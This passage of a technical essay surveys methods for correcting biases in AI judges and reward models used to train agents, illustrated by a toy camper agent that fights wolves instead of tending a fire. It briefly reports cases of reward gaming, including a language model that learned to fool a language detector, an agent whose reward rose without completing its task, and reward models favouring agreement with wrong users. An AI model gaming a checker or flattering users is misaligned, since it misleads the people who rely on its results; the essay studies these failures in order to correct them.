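In its tests, an agent trained with goal-baseline regularization, with "a car" as the baseline and "a car is driving safely" as the goal, averaged 0.2 km/h and never completed a route. The agent with contrasting goals succeeded on 93% of routes, but its reward also included speed, lane position and heading, read directly from the simulator. This vehicle data probably explains much of the gain, because an agent trained by a rival method with only a negative text also barely moved, then succeeded on 67% of routes when the researchers added a reward for speed. *DriveMind* (2025)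 makes the related criticism that the single-goal baseline may reward ambiguous or unsafe states that partly match the goal.

For the camper, the pair could be "a campsite at night with a strong fire" and "a campsite at night with cold ashes". A wolf in the picture would add about the same similarity to both, so most of its effect would cancel. But to write that pair, the designer must already know that the fire matters.

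### Scoring the same events in different words

Suppose the judge gives the fight 0.9 when the caption is vivid ("the camper beats back a snarling wolf") and 0.6 when it is flat ("the camper fights a wolf for one turn"). It gives the turn at the fire 0.4 when the caption is vivid and 0.1 when it is flat. If the captions are vivid about wolves and flat about fires, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, as before. The wording accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 gap, and the events account for the other 0.5. Using flat captions throughout would lower the required weight on survival from 3.2 to 2.0, but the judge would still score the fight higher.

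The difficulty is getting two captions that differ only in wording. A language model can rewrite thousands of them, but it tends to change other things too, such as spelling and grammar. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, dealt with this by rewriting twice. Let R be the reward model, and let Re(y, w) be text y rewritten so that it has an attribute (w = 1) or lacks it (w = 0). For a text y that has the attribute, the obvious estimate of the attribute's effect is

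R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE instead rewrites the text a second time, back to its original state, and compares the two rewrites:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so its habits affect both scores and cancel on average.

Reber and colleagues tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Their method, RATE, instead compares the first rewrite with a second, in which GPT-4o made the review begin with a vowel again. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Adding more typos moved the single-rewrite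 estimate further from zero but not the RATE estimate.

On several leading reward models, RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of average rewards for long and short texts did. Some of what looks like a preference for length may therefore come from other differences between those texts. Similarly, if captions about wolves are also longer and better written, a higher average score for them doesn't show that the judge favors wolves.

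RATE gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. Rewriting for vividness probably violates the first condition. To make "the camper adds a log" vivid, a model may invent a dying fire, and to flatten a wolf fight, it may leave out the camper's injury. The second rewrite can't restore a fact that the first one dropped. A designer can reduce the problem by extracting the facts from each version, such as the number of logs, and discarding pairs whose facts differ.

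RATE also measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues note that it is unclear how a measured sensitivity affects a model trained on the reward. Motif's agents learned different behavior from two prompts with nearly the same meaning, which suggests that small effects of wording can matter.

### Training the reward model on controlled pairs

The same kind of rewriting can provide training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. A reward model trained on these pairs and on ordinary human preferences learned to score the better version higher.

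A second set of pairs taught it what to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues took two answers to one question, attached them to an unrelated question, and labeled them a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), each tie adds this to the training loss:

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is smallest at Δ = 0, so training pushes the two rewards together. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so a reward model that still scores one higher must be responding to something like length or style.

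For the camper, one pair of the first kind would be two reports of the same day, one with four turns at the fire and the other with three. A tie would pair a wolf caption with a fire caption, both scored for an unrelated task, such as repairing a radio. Training on such ties would correct a judge that scores wolves higher in general, even if no one had identified that bias.

With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the base model, a pairwise reward model trained this way scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for an earlier method, RRM. An agent's reward requires a version that gives each answer its own score. That version scored 85.5%, compared with 79.1% for standard training and 83.5% for RRM, but it scored lower than RRM on the hardest chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

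A second benchmark, reWordBench, applies changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant comments. The pairwise model beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. However, its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, a drop only slightly smaller than RRM's 21.5%. The training improved overall accuracy more clearly than it reduced sensitivity to wording.

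Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties from paraphrases. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change content that matters, making the tie label wrong. Ties made from unrelated questions avoid rewriting and did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in content. All the versions with ties did better than training on the improved and worsened answers alone. The remaining weak point is that the list of attributes can omit the fire, just as a list of prerequisites can.

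### Removing a bias inside the reward model

Rewording needs extra calls to a model, and new training data needs a new round of training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead edited the internal activations of finished reward models. A reward model turns a text into a long vector h, and a final layer turns h into the reward. To find the direction that represents an unwanted feature, they averaged h over texts with the feature, subtracted the average over texts without it, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then removed it from every new text's vector:

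h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α is 1 for complete removal.

Suppose the final layer computes 0.1 plus 0.8 times the vector's component along a "drama" direction, which is 1 for a fight and 0 for a turn at the fire. With α = 1, both score 0.1, so any positive weight on survival is enough to favor the fire. With α = 0.5, the fight still scores 0.5. With α = 1.5, the fight scores −0.3, and the camper would have a reason to avoid wolves even when it has turns to spare.

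Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. The oldest model preferred wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent that preference, penalized correct answers for being wordy. Removing the length direction reduced both errors. On a broader benchmark, the correlation between the oldest model's rewards and text length fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

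They also removed a direction for hedged language. Before the removal, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterward the drop was smaller, and the models still preferred direct answers on questions they got right. With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The best removal strength, α, varied between models. One test measured whether a reward model favors statements of high confidence when the answer is correct. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 for another, which did best at α = 0.5. At α = 1.5, the first model's correlation was close to zero.

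Some biases were hard to correct with this method. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred agreeing with it in 24 to 63% of cases, even on questions they could answer correctly. Removing the direction for agreement also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused other losses. Agreement is sometimes a sign of a good response, and the models' activations did not separate those cases from the bad ones.

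None of these studies tested removing drama. Drama might be easy to isolate, like length, which a designer can vary while holding everything else fixed. It might also be hard to isolate, like agreement, because dramatic events sometimes matter, as when a wolf at the tent is both exciting and dangerous. Pairs of vivid and flat captions would give a direction for wording, and removing it would leave the reward for the event itself in place. Pairs of wolf and fire captions would give a direction that mixes drama with danger. The method also requires access to the model's activations. A designer usually has that access for a reward model fitted to a judge's preferences, but not for a judge that runs on a company's servers.

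### Informativeness bias

Correcting for length doesn't remove a judge's preference for texts that offer more content. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies this preference in judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that no name was visible. The other gave a name and said it was carved on a bench. The judge picked the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name couldn't be determined.

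To measure the bias, the researchers first had GPT-4o choose the more informative answer in each pair, based on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. GPT-4o did not see the image and was told to ignore correctness. The researchers then split the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where they had preferred the less informative one. The informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A judge that weighed correctness properly would be about equally accurate on both groups, so its bias would be near zero.

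On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where the more informative answer was better and on 26.3% of the other pairs, a bias of 59.0 points. Its overall accuracy of 66.5% obscures this bias because only 32% of the pairs are of the second kind. With equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would have been about 56%, not much better than guessing. Removing the image lowered overall accuracy by only one point.

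Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, by splitting the pairs according to whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, a little over half its informativeness bias. When they kept only pairs whose answers were nearly the same length, the informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so length can account for only part of it.

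### Comparing answers with a corrected version

The judge often knows the right answer, so it can answer the question first and then compare both candidates with its own answer. This lowered GPT-4o's bias but also its overall accuracy. Zou and colleagues had more success with BIRCH, which builds a reference answer from the candidates. The judge checks each candidate against the image, corrects or removes unsupported claims, and explains why. For example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't confirm the aircraft model. It then merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, and compares the original candidates with it.

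| GPT-4o as judge | All pairs | More informative answer is better | More informative answer is worse | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Its own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 20.3 |

The plain reference did worse because it was short and left out many true details, which the judge then treated as errors. In one case, the judge rejected an answer for mentioning a sign's position, even though the position was correct. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the 32% of pairs where the more informative answer was worse, but fell by 4.6 points on the other 68%. The anchor avoids these omissions because it contains every detail from both candidates, either confirmed or corrected.

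BIRCH improved all eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested, though none is a current leading model. Models with weak vision gained less because they wrote worse anchors. In a timing test on one small model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. The bias is still large even with BIRCH. When the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o with BIRCH picked the better answer 45.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

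For an agent's reward, BIRCH would help most with false captions. Suppose one caption describes a wolf fight beside a roaring fire, another mentions two logs, and the game state shows that the fire is nearly out. The anchor would include the fight, the two logs and the low fire, so the first caption would lose the advantage it gained by calling the fire roaring. But if the caption describes only the wolf fight, and the fight happened, BIRCH would have no false claim to correct.

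The two-group measurement is useful even without BIRCH. A designer could collect pairs of attempts with known outcomes, then compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where the more eventful attempt succeeded with its accuracy on pairs where the duller one did. The camping trip is too simple for this comparison, because every surviving trip has at most six fights and every fatal one has at least seven. A judge that favors the trip with more fights would be wrong about every pair of one surviving and one fatal trip.

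### Asking what would have happened without an action

Deletion comparisons measure importance directly, because they depend on the outcome instead of the description. Suppose the camper tended the fire four times and survived. Replacing any one of those turns with a fight would be fatal, so each gets a credit of 1. With five such turns, the camper would survive any single replacement, so none of them gets credit.

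The table also shows the reverse case, in which a turn at the fire replaces a fight. The last column gives the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a result among its contributors. The calculation starts with a trip made up entirely of fights and averages what each real turn adds over all the orders in which the real turns could replace those fights.

| Turns at the fire | Outcome | Credit per turn at the fire | Credit per fight | Shapley value per turn at the fire |
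|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Death | none to replace | 0 | none |
| 3 | Death | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Survival | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Survival | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | Survival | 0 | none to replace | 0.10 |

If the agent's reward is the sum of the credits for its turns at the fire, a trip with four such turns earns 4, while a trip with five earns 0, the same as a fatal trip. The Shapley values always add up to 1 for a trip the camper survives, so they don't penalize caution. But calculating them exactly requires the outcomes of many combinations of turns. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) mentions a method, SCAR, that uses Shapley values to divide a language model's reward among the words it wrote.

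All-or-nothing credit is more reasonable when averaged over many varied trips. If a camper chooses each action by coin toss, a turn spent tending the fire is decisive when exactly three of the other nine turns are also spent tending it, which happens 16.4% of the time. The average credit for tending is therefore 0.164, which matches the true difference in survival probability between tending and fighting on that turn. But if a camper always fights, changing any single turn leaves the outcome the same, so every credit is zero and the camper learns nothing.

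These calculations assume that someone knows what would have happened. In a simulator, the designer can restore the state before the action, replace the action and play on. Chance events then add noise, because the second run may be luckier than the first. If A and B are the two outcomes, the variance of their difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

so it shrinks when the same luck affects both runs. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this old simulation technique to training language-model agents, by using the same random numbers in both runs. For the camper, both runs would have the same rain and the same wolves.

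When nobody can rerun the task, a language model can guess the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method called C3, which replaces one turn with a default and has a language model estimate how the rest would have gone. According to the survey, such a guess is only a proxy unless someone has checked it against real reruns, and knowing how an attempt ended doesn't separate luck from good decisions.

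The judge's guess about what would have happened otherwise can reintroduce the skew toward dramatic actions. A judge that has learned from stories may predict that a camper who ignores a wolf gets eaten, although wolves never kill anyone in this task. On a trip with six fights and four turns at the fire, it would then give each fight a credit of 1, the same as each turn at the fire. Averaging over more trips would not remove this error, but testing even a few dozen of the judge's predictions in the simulator would expose it.

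*TRACER* (2026) replaces the guess with a small model trained to predict outcomes. Its agent decides how much of each tool's output to keep in a limited memory. The predictor estimates how bad the later outcome will be after the agent's choice, and how bad it would be if the agent had kept one tool's output in full. The difference counts against the decision about that tool. Because the predictor could be wrong, the system also divides part of the penalty for a failure equally among the active tools. Dividing a penalty of 1 for the camper's death in the same way would give each of ten fights −0.1, even for the camper whose fights get no credit when they are replaced one at a time. This would make fighting less likely, so the camper would try the fire more often, though the penalty wouldn't identify the fire as the solution.

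## Adjusting scores for how often events occur and are described

Reporting bias is a gap between how often events occur and how often text describes them, so adjusting a score by a frequency seems like a direct way to correct it. The effect depends on which frequency the designer uses. Dividing by how often an event has occurred in the agent's experience shrinks rewards for repetition. Subtracting the rate at which the judge issues a reward shrinks rewards that it issues too easily. Dividing by how often text mentions an event targets reporting bias itself. For the camper, these frequencies might be ten fights in one trip, a judge that reports a victory over wolves on 60% of turns, and text that mentions twenty wolf fights for every tended fire.

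### Dividing by repeat counts

Motif, the NetHack system, divides each message's score r by a power of N, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game:

r / N^β

Motif uses β = 3, so the second appearance earns an eighth of the score and the third a twenty-seventh.

Klissarov and colleagues tried other exponents on the score task. Performance held up across a wide range of values but failed at β = 0, which removes the count. The judge's preferences encouraged the agent to interact with armor and weapons, a standard strategy in NetHack. But the actions available in that task didn't include using such items, so the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking interactions it couldn't carry out. Here the count compensated for the judge's lack of information about the agent's available actions, which is a different problem from overvaluing dramatic behavior.

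If the camper's two captions never change and we ignore Motif's median cutoff, the kth fight earns 0.9/k^β and the kth turn at the fire earns 0.1/k^β. The table gives the number of turns at the fire that maximizes the total, and the survival weight w needed to make surviving the best plan.

| β | Best number of turns at the fire | Highest total | Survival weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0000 | above 3.2 |
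| 1 | 1 | 2.6461 | above 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4997 | above 0.015 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1901 | above 0.0011 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0809 | any |

With Motif's exponent, the camper tends the fire three times and dies, because a fourth turn would lower the total to 1.1890. A survival weight of about 0.0011 is enough to offset this loss, compared with the 3.2 needed without the count. If the median cutoff set the fire's score to zero, the camper would go back to ten fights, and the weight would have to exceed 0.0065.

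The camper survives at β = 4 only because four turns at the fire happen to be enough. As β grows, the best plan approaches an even split of five fights and five turns at the fire, regardless of how many turns at the fire survival requires. If survival required six, the camper would die at any β without an environment reward.

The more useful effect is a limit on the total. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds about 1.202, so one caption can't contribute more than 1.202 times its score, however often it appears. The designer can therefore calculate a limit from the list of captions, which isn't possible with a plain sum. The camper's two captions together stay below 1.202 on a trip of any length. On the hundred-turn trip, the necessary weight falls from 32 to about 0.00001.

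But that list may be long. Motif counts exact messages, so killing a newt, a gecko and a cave spider starts three separate counts. If each of ten wolves had its own caption, ten fights would again earn 9.0, while four identical turns at the fire would earn only 0.118. The weight would then have to exceed 3.48, which is higher than with no correction. Dramatic events probably get more varied captions than routine ones, so a designer who uses counts should count kinds of event instead of wordings.

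Dividing by counts also devalues repetition that the task requires. The camper's fourth turn at the fire decides whether the fire keeps burning, yet that turn earns 0.1/64, or about 0.0016. If the judge gave 0.05 for looking at the stars, the first look would earn 32 times as much.

### Whether false rewards do more harm than missing ones

A judge can also give a reward too often because it mistakes other behavior for success. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that such false positives do more damage than false negatives, where correct behavior goes unrewarded. Their correction, BiMI, reduces false positives but allows more false negatives.

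Researchers trained agents to follow written walkthroughs in three settings: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a survival game called Crafter, and Minigrid, where the agent visits objects in a set order. A vision-language model scored the agent's behavior by its embedding similarity to the current instruction. The model gave high scores even when the researchers played a trajectory backward, negated the instruction, or cut off half of a two-part task. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards across large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

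Averaged over the three settings, agents trained with these rewards scored 41 to 49% lower than agents trained with DEIR, a novelty bonus that uses no language model. This happened even though the judge did well on test data. In Crafter, about 98% of its positive verdicts on that data were correct, but an agent in training reaches situations that the test data doesn't contain.

Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by building artificial rewards from the game's true state. One version omitted some correct rewards, while another gave all of them but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong locations. As errors covered more of the map, the added rewards hurt performance more than the omissions did.

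The table shows results from a second experiment in Montezuma's Revenge. It lists how often agents got through three rooms and the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster. Agents in the last four rows also received the novelty bonus from Random Network Distillation.

| Reward for following instructions | Success rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no novelty bonus | 0% | none succeeded |
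| Correct, and no novelty bonus | 100% | 0.287 |
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Correct, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Correct locations, but in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

In the last case, the agent kept trying to follow the final instruction, which was to walk left to the door, before it had the key. The novelty bonus was not enough to stop this.

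Missing rewards do little harm only if something else makes the agent explore. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only a novelty bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, since it gets no reward for following any instruction. In that case, missing rewards did almost no harm. But in the first two rows, where the agent has no novelty bonus, removing the instruction rewards lowered success from 100% to zero.

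The paper also gives a theoretical argument that treats the judge's score as an estimate of future reward. It builds on a theorem by Cheng and colleagues to show that if the score only underestimates future reward, the error it introduces has a known upper limit. A single overestimate can break the condition behind that limit, and the agent may then seek out more overestimated states. The argument compares worst cases, so it doesn't show that an overestimate is worse in every task.

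Whether overvaluing or undervaluing an event does more harm depends on how the score reaches the agent. Wiewiora's result suggested that in shaping, undervaluing the fire does more harm than overvaluing the wolf, because the score acts as a starting guess and experience corrects an overestimate. When the score is added to the reward, a false positive is rewarded again on each visit, so experience confirms the error.

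Later studies support part of the asymmetry. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language judge's scores. Its reward rose throughout training, but it never completed the task. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested missing rewards on language models, using a checker that rejected every answer in English. This delayed learning but didn't stop it, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and another to fool the language detector. According to the paper, though, a model can't improve at all in a domain where the checker rejects every answer.

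That last case resembles a judge that never rewards tending the fire, whatever wording or language the camper uses. *RoboReward* (2026) also warns about both errors, and describes a robot that opened a drawer but got only 2 points out of 5 from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. It finds that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt if the untrained model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. A camper that habitually fights before training is in this position, because it beats wolves on every trip but never survives one.

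### Subtracting the judge's own reward rate

BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information, first converts the similarity score into a yes or no. The designer collects trajectories that fulfill their instructions, has the judge score them, and uses those scores to pick a threshold q. The agent receives no reward until a trajectory's score reaches q, then receives a single reward and moves on to the next instruction. The earlier methods gave rewards on every step until the rewards for an instruction reached a cap.

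The threshold method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use known examples to control an error rate. For the judge to accept at least 90% of correct trajectories, q should be near the 10th percentile of their scores. The procedure printed in the paper instead sets q near the 90th percentile, which would reject about 90% of them. The paper reports that the judge recognized 95 to 98% of correct trajectories, so the researchers probably used a threshold near the low end of the scores.

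A threshold alone can help. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot judge that answered yes or no was too optimistic. Counting an attempt as a success only if the judge's probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a set of 40 hand-labeled attempts. For the camper, a threshold of 0.8 would do harm because it would accept the fight but reject the turn at the fire.

BiMI then subtracts the judge's own reward rate. For an instruction l, let p(l) be the share of steps on which the judge accepted l while the agent followed its previous policy. The reward is

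max(1 − p(l), 0) if the judge accepts, and 0 if it doesn't

If the judge accepts "climb the ladder" on 70% of steps, the agent earns 0.3 each time the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts it on only 2% of steps, the agent earns 0.98. This adjustment comes from mutual information, which measures how much information one variable provides about another. A verdict the judge almost always gives provides little information about what the agent has just done.

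Suppose a designer subtracts this rate from the camper's rewards but rewards every turn the judge accepts. The judge accepts fights and rejects turns at the fire. While the camper fights on all ten turns, p is 1 and the fights earn nothing, so any positive reward for survival favors the fire. Once the camper settles on six fights and four turns at the fire, p falls to 0.6 and each fight earns 0.4. Ten fights would then earn 4.0, and the surviving trip would earn 2.4 + w. Unless w exceeds 1.6, the camper has a reason to return to fighting on every turn, which raises p and removes the reward again. BiMI avoids this cycle by rewarding each instruction only once.

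The table shows results for one of the two judges, Pixl2R, which uses only the latest image. The score combines success rates on all the subtasks.

| Reward added to the environment's | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
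| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Similarity score and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the plain similarity reward's score in Minigrid and raised its score in Montezuma's Revenge by 14%. With the second judge, which looks at several images, the gains were smaller, at 74% in Minigrid and 4% in Montezuma's Revenge. Huang and colleagues expected a larger gain in Montezuma's Revenge. They explain that BiMI's rewards are accurate but rare, so the agent still goes long stretches without any.

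Adding a novelty bonus filled those stretches and raised the Montezuma score to 0.267, well above the 0.174 from novelty alone. In Minigrid, the same combination scored 57.7, compared with 55.5 for novelty alone, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. BiMI's main benefit there was preventing the harm caused by the judge's plain similarity score, which had lowered the novelty-seeking agent's score from 55.5 to 17.3.

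Crafter, the setting most like the camping trip, is the exception. The player has to find food and water, sleep in shelter and defend itself against monsters. The threshold alone raised the score from 9.40 to 10.7, but subtracting p(l) lowered it to 7.95. The paper's appendix attributes this to tasks such as drinking water, which the agent has to repeat to stay alive. Repetition raised p(l), which lowered the reward for these tasks. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, for example by exempting drinking from the subtraction.

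They also describe a problem with the fixed list of instructions they had added, which led toward mining a diamond but had no instructions for zombie attacks. Every agent that used a judge in Crafter did worse than the agent with no added reward. A better correction for frequency would not have supplied the missing instructions.

### Correcting for how often text mentions something

Neither counts nor BiMI uses any information about text. A correction for text frequency has to compare how likely a model finds a description in a given context with how likely it finds the same description anyway. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

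PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)]

It is positive if the context x makes y more likely than usual. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used it in *Surface Form Competition* for multiple-choice questions, which models at the time often answered by picking the option with the highest probability. One question was what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option, "whirlpool bath", got a low probability because it is a rare phrase and because "bathtub", which wasn't among the options, took most of the probability.

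Their correction divides by the option's probability after a short neutral phrase. To judge how well "it was 3am" continues "The bar closed because", it computes

P("it was 3am" | "The bar closed because") / P("it was 3am" | "because")

Holtzman and colleagues connect this to reporting bias, since a language model learns what people are likely to write, which differs from what is plausible. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on questions about causes and effects, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions, and from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage.

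Invented numbers show how PMI could help in the camper example. After "The camper survived the night because", a model gives "it fought off a wolf" a probability of 0.04 and "it kept the fire going" 0.01. After "because" alone, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001. The wolf is four times as likely as the fire in the full context, but that context only doubles the wolf's probability while making the fire ten times as likely, so PMI scores the fire higher.

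Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, corrected the model's answers instead of its descriptions. They found that GPT-3 favored labels common in text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across classes, the correlation between a label's frequency in text and how often the model chose it was 0.67.

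Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". In one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as positive with a probability of 61.8%. The method divides the probability of "positive" by 0.618 and that of "negative" by 0.382, which gives the two labels equal scores for "N/A", and then applies the same division to real reviews. Zhao and colleagues averaged the result over three content-free inputs. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points.

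This correction fails for a judge that answers whether a caption shows progress, for the same reason that subtracting a neutral caption's score fails. It moves the scores of all captions in the same direction, so the wolf still scores higher.

The designer would have to remove the content from the goal and keep the caption. Suppose the judge gives the fight 0.9 when the goal is survival and 0.8 when the goal is "N/A", and gives the turn at the fire 0.1 and 0.05. Dividing the first score by the second gives 1.125 for the fight and 2 for the turn at the fire, so the turn scores higher. Subtracting gives 0.1 and 0.05, so the fight still scores higher and survival needs a weight above 0.2. Zhao and colleagues mention both methods, and found that division worked better for choosing among labels and subtraction for generating text. Their result doesn't show which method suits a reward.

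### What newer tests found

The empty input can itself be misleading. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model leans toward a match because the two texts are identical. A judge that compares a caption with a goal could make the same mistake.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that many calibration methods, including contextual calibration, only shift the point at which a model switches from one label to another. If the model's ranking is backward, shifting that point can do no better than guessing. In the paper's example, a model with 30% accuracy reaches 50% after such a shift and 80% after a correction that can also reverse the ranking.

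Their own method multiplies the model's log-odds by a slope and adds a constant, and it learns both from the labeled examples in the prompt. A negative slope reverses the ranking. On a five-way sentiment task with eight examples, the method raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from about 25% to 44%. The camper's judge also has its ranking backward, so it would need a negative slope, and learning one requires correctly labeled examples.

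Many current judges are chat services that give a written answer without exact probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested whether a model can estimate PMI when asked for the probabilities in words. In one data set, people named the first word that came to mind after a cue. After "shove", 94% said "push", which made up 0.05% of answers overall. The PMI is therefore log(0.94/0.0005), or 7.54.

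To estimate P(y | x), their method lists the true answer among several others and adds the option "other". Without that option, the model has to spread all its probability over the listed answers and overestimates each one. The method gave the best estimates of P(y | x) on all three data sets, but full PMI was harder to estimate. The best correlation with the true ranking was 0.78, and on two of the data sets the main difficulty was estimating the base rate, P(y).

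For word associations, the base rate mattered so much that ranking pairs by the true P(y) alone gave a correlation of 0.86. A model may know roughly how common "push" is in English, but the calculation needs its frequency among the answers in this experiment. A reward would also depend on which frequency is used, because wolf fights appear at different rates in all text, in camping stories, and in the captions of one simulator.

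Removing the base rate can also discard useful information. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) studied models that match images with captions. The model's estimate of how likely a caption was without the image helped it reject wrong captions that were odd sentences nobody would write. But when the wrong captions were realistic, this estimate biased the model toward common captions that didn't fit the image, and removing it could help. *MASS* (2025) proposes using PMI to correct this bias.

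Reward models may also favor common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models trained to rate chat answers. All ten gave higher scores to more frequent English words when asked for the best thing, and seven still did when asked for the worst. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a related preference among model judges for text they find easy to predict. If a reward model prefers "fire" because it is a common word, dividing by word frequency corrects that preference but not the one for dramatic events. A designer has to measure which frequency drives the score before correcting for it.

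### Mutual information in agent rewards

PMI is still used to evaluate language models. For example, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to three multiple-choice benchmarks. It is rarer in agent rewards, where existing versions correct for something other than how often text mentions an event.

BiMI's p(l) is the judge's acceptance rate. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compares an image's similarity to the goal with its similarity to other goals, and gives a reward of 1 if the goal's share is above a threshold. This discounts images that resemble every goal. Before the agent acts, *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models* (2022) ranks a language model's plans using a weighted form of mutual information.

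*AgentBrew* (2026) comes closest. It trains tool-using agents on recorded trajectories and first has a model infer which task I each recording was about. The credit for step k is the amount by which that step makes the task description easier to predict:

log P(I | steps 1 to k) − log P(I | steps 1 to k − 1)

The credits for all steps add up to the PMI between the task and the whole trajectory. Dividing by P(I) corrects for how common the task description is, and this correction is the same for every step, so it doesn't change how the steps compare.

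This rule would probably favor the camper's fights, because it measures how well a step identifies the task, which a step can do without contributing to it. If the task description is "survive a night among wolves", the first fight makes the word "wolves" much easier to predict, while adding a log to the fire could happen on almost any camping trip. Later fights would add little, because the first has already revealed that the task involves wolves.

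*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the calibration methods need a fixed list of possible labels. They can therefore be applied to yes-or-no verdicts but not to free-form captions of events. None of these systems divides an event's reward by how often text mentions the event, so there is no evidence yet on what an agent would learn from such a reward.

### Frequency and value

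Dividing scores by text frequency may not work even with perfect frequencies. If text mentions twenty wolf fights for every tended fire, the division changes their scores from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.045 and 0.1, so tending the fire scores higher. But if the camper can also kick a pebble, which the judge scores at 0.01 and text mentions a thousandth as often as tending a fire, the adjusted score for kicking is 10, and the camper would kick pebbles until it died. People leave many things out of text because they don't matter, as Gordon and Van Durme observed about scratches on the left arm.

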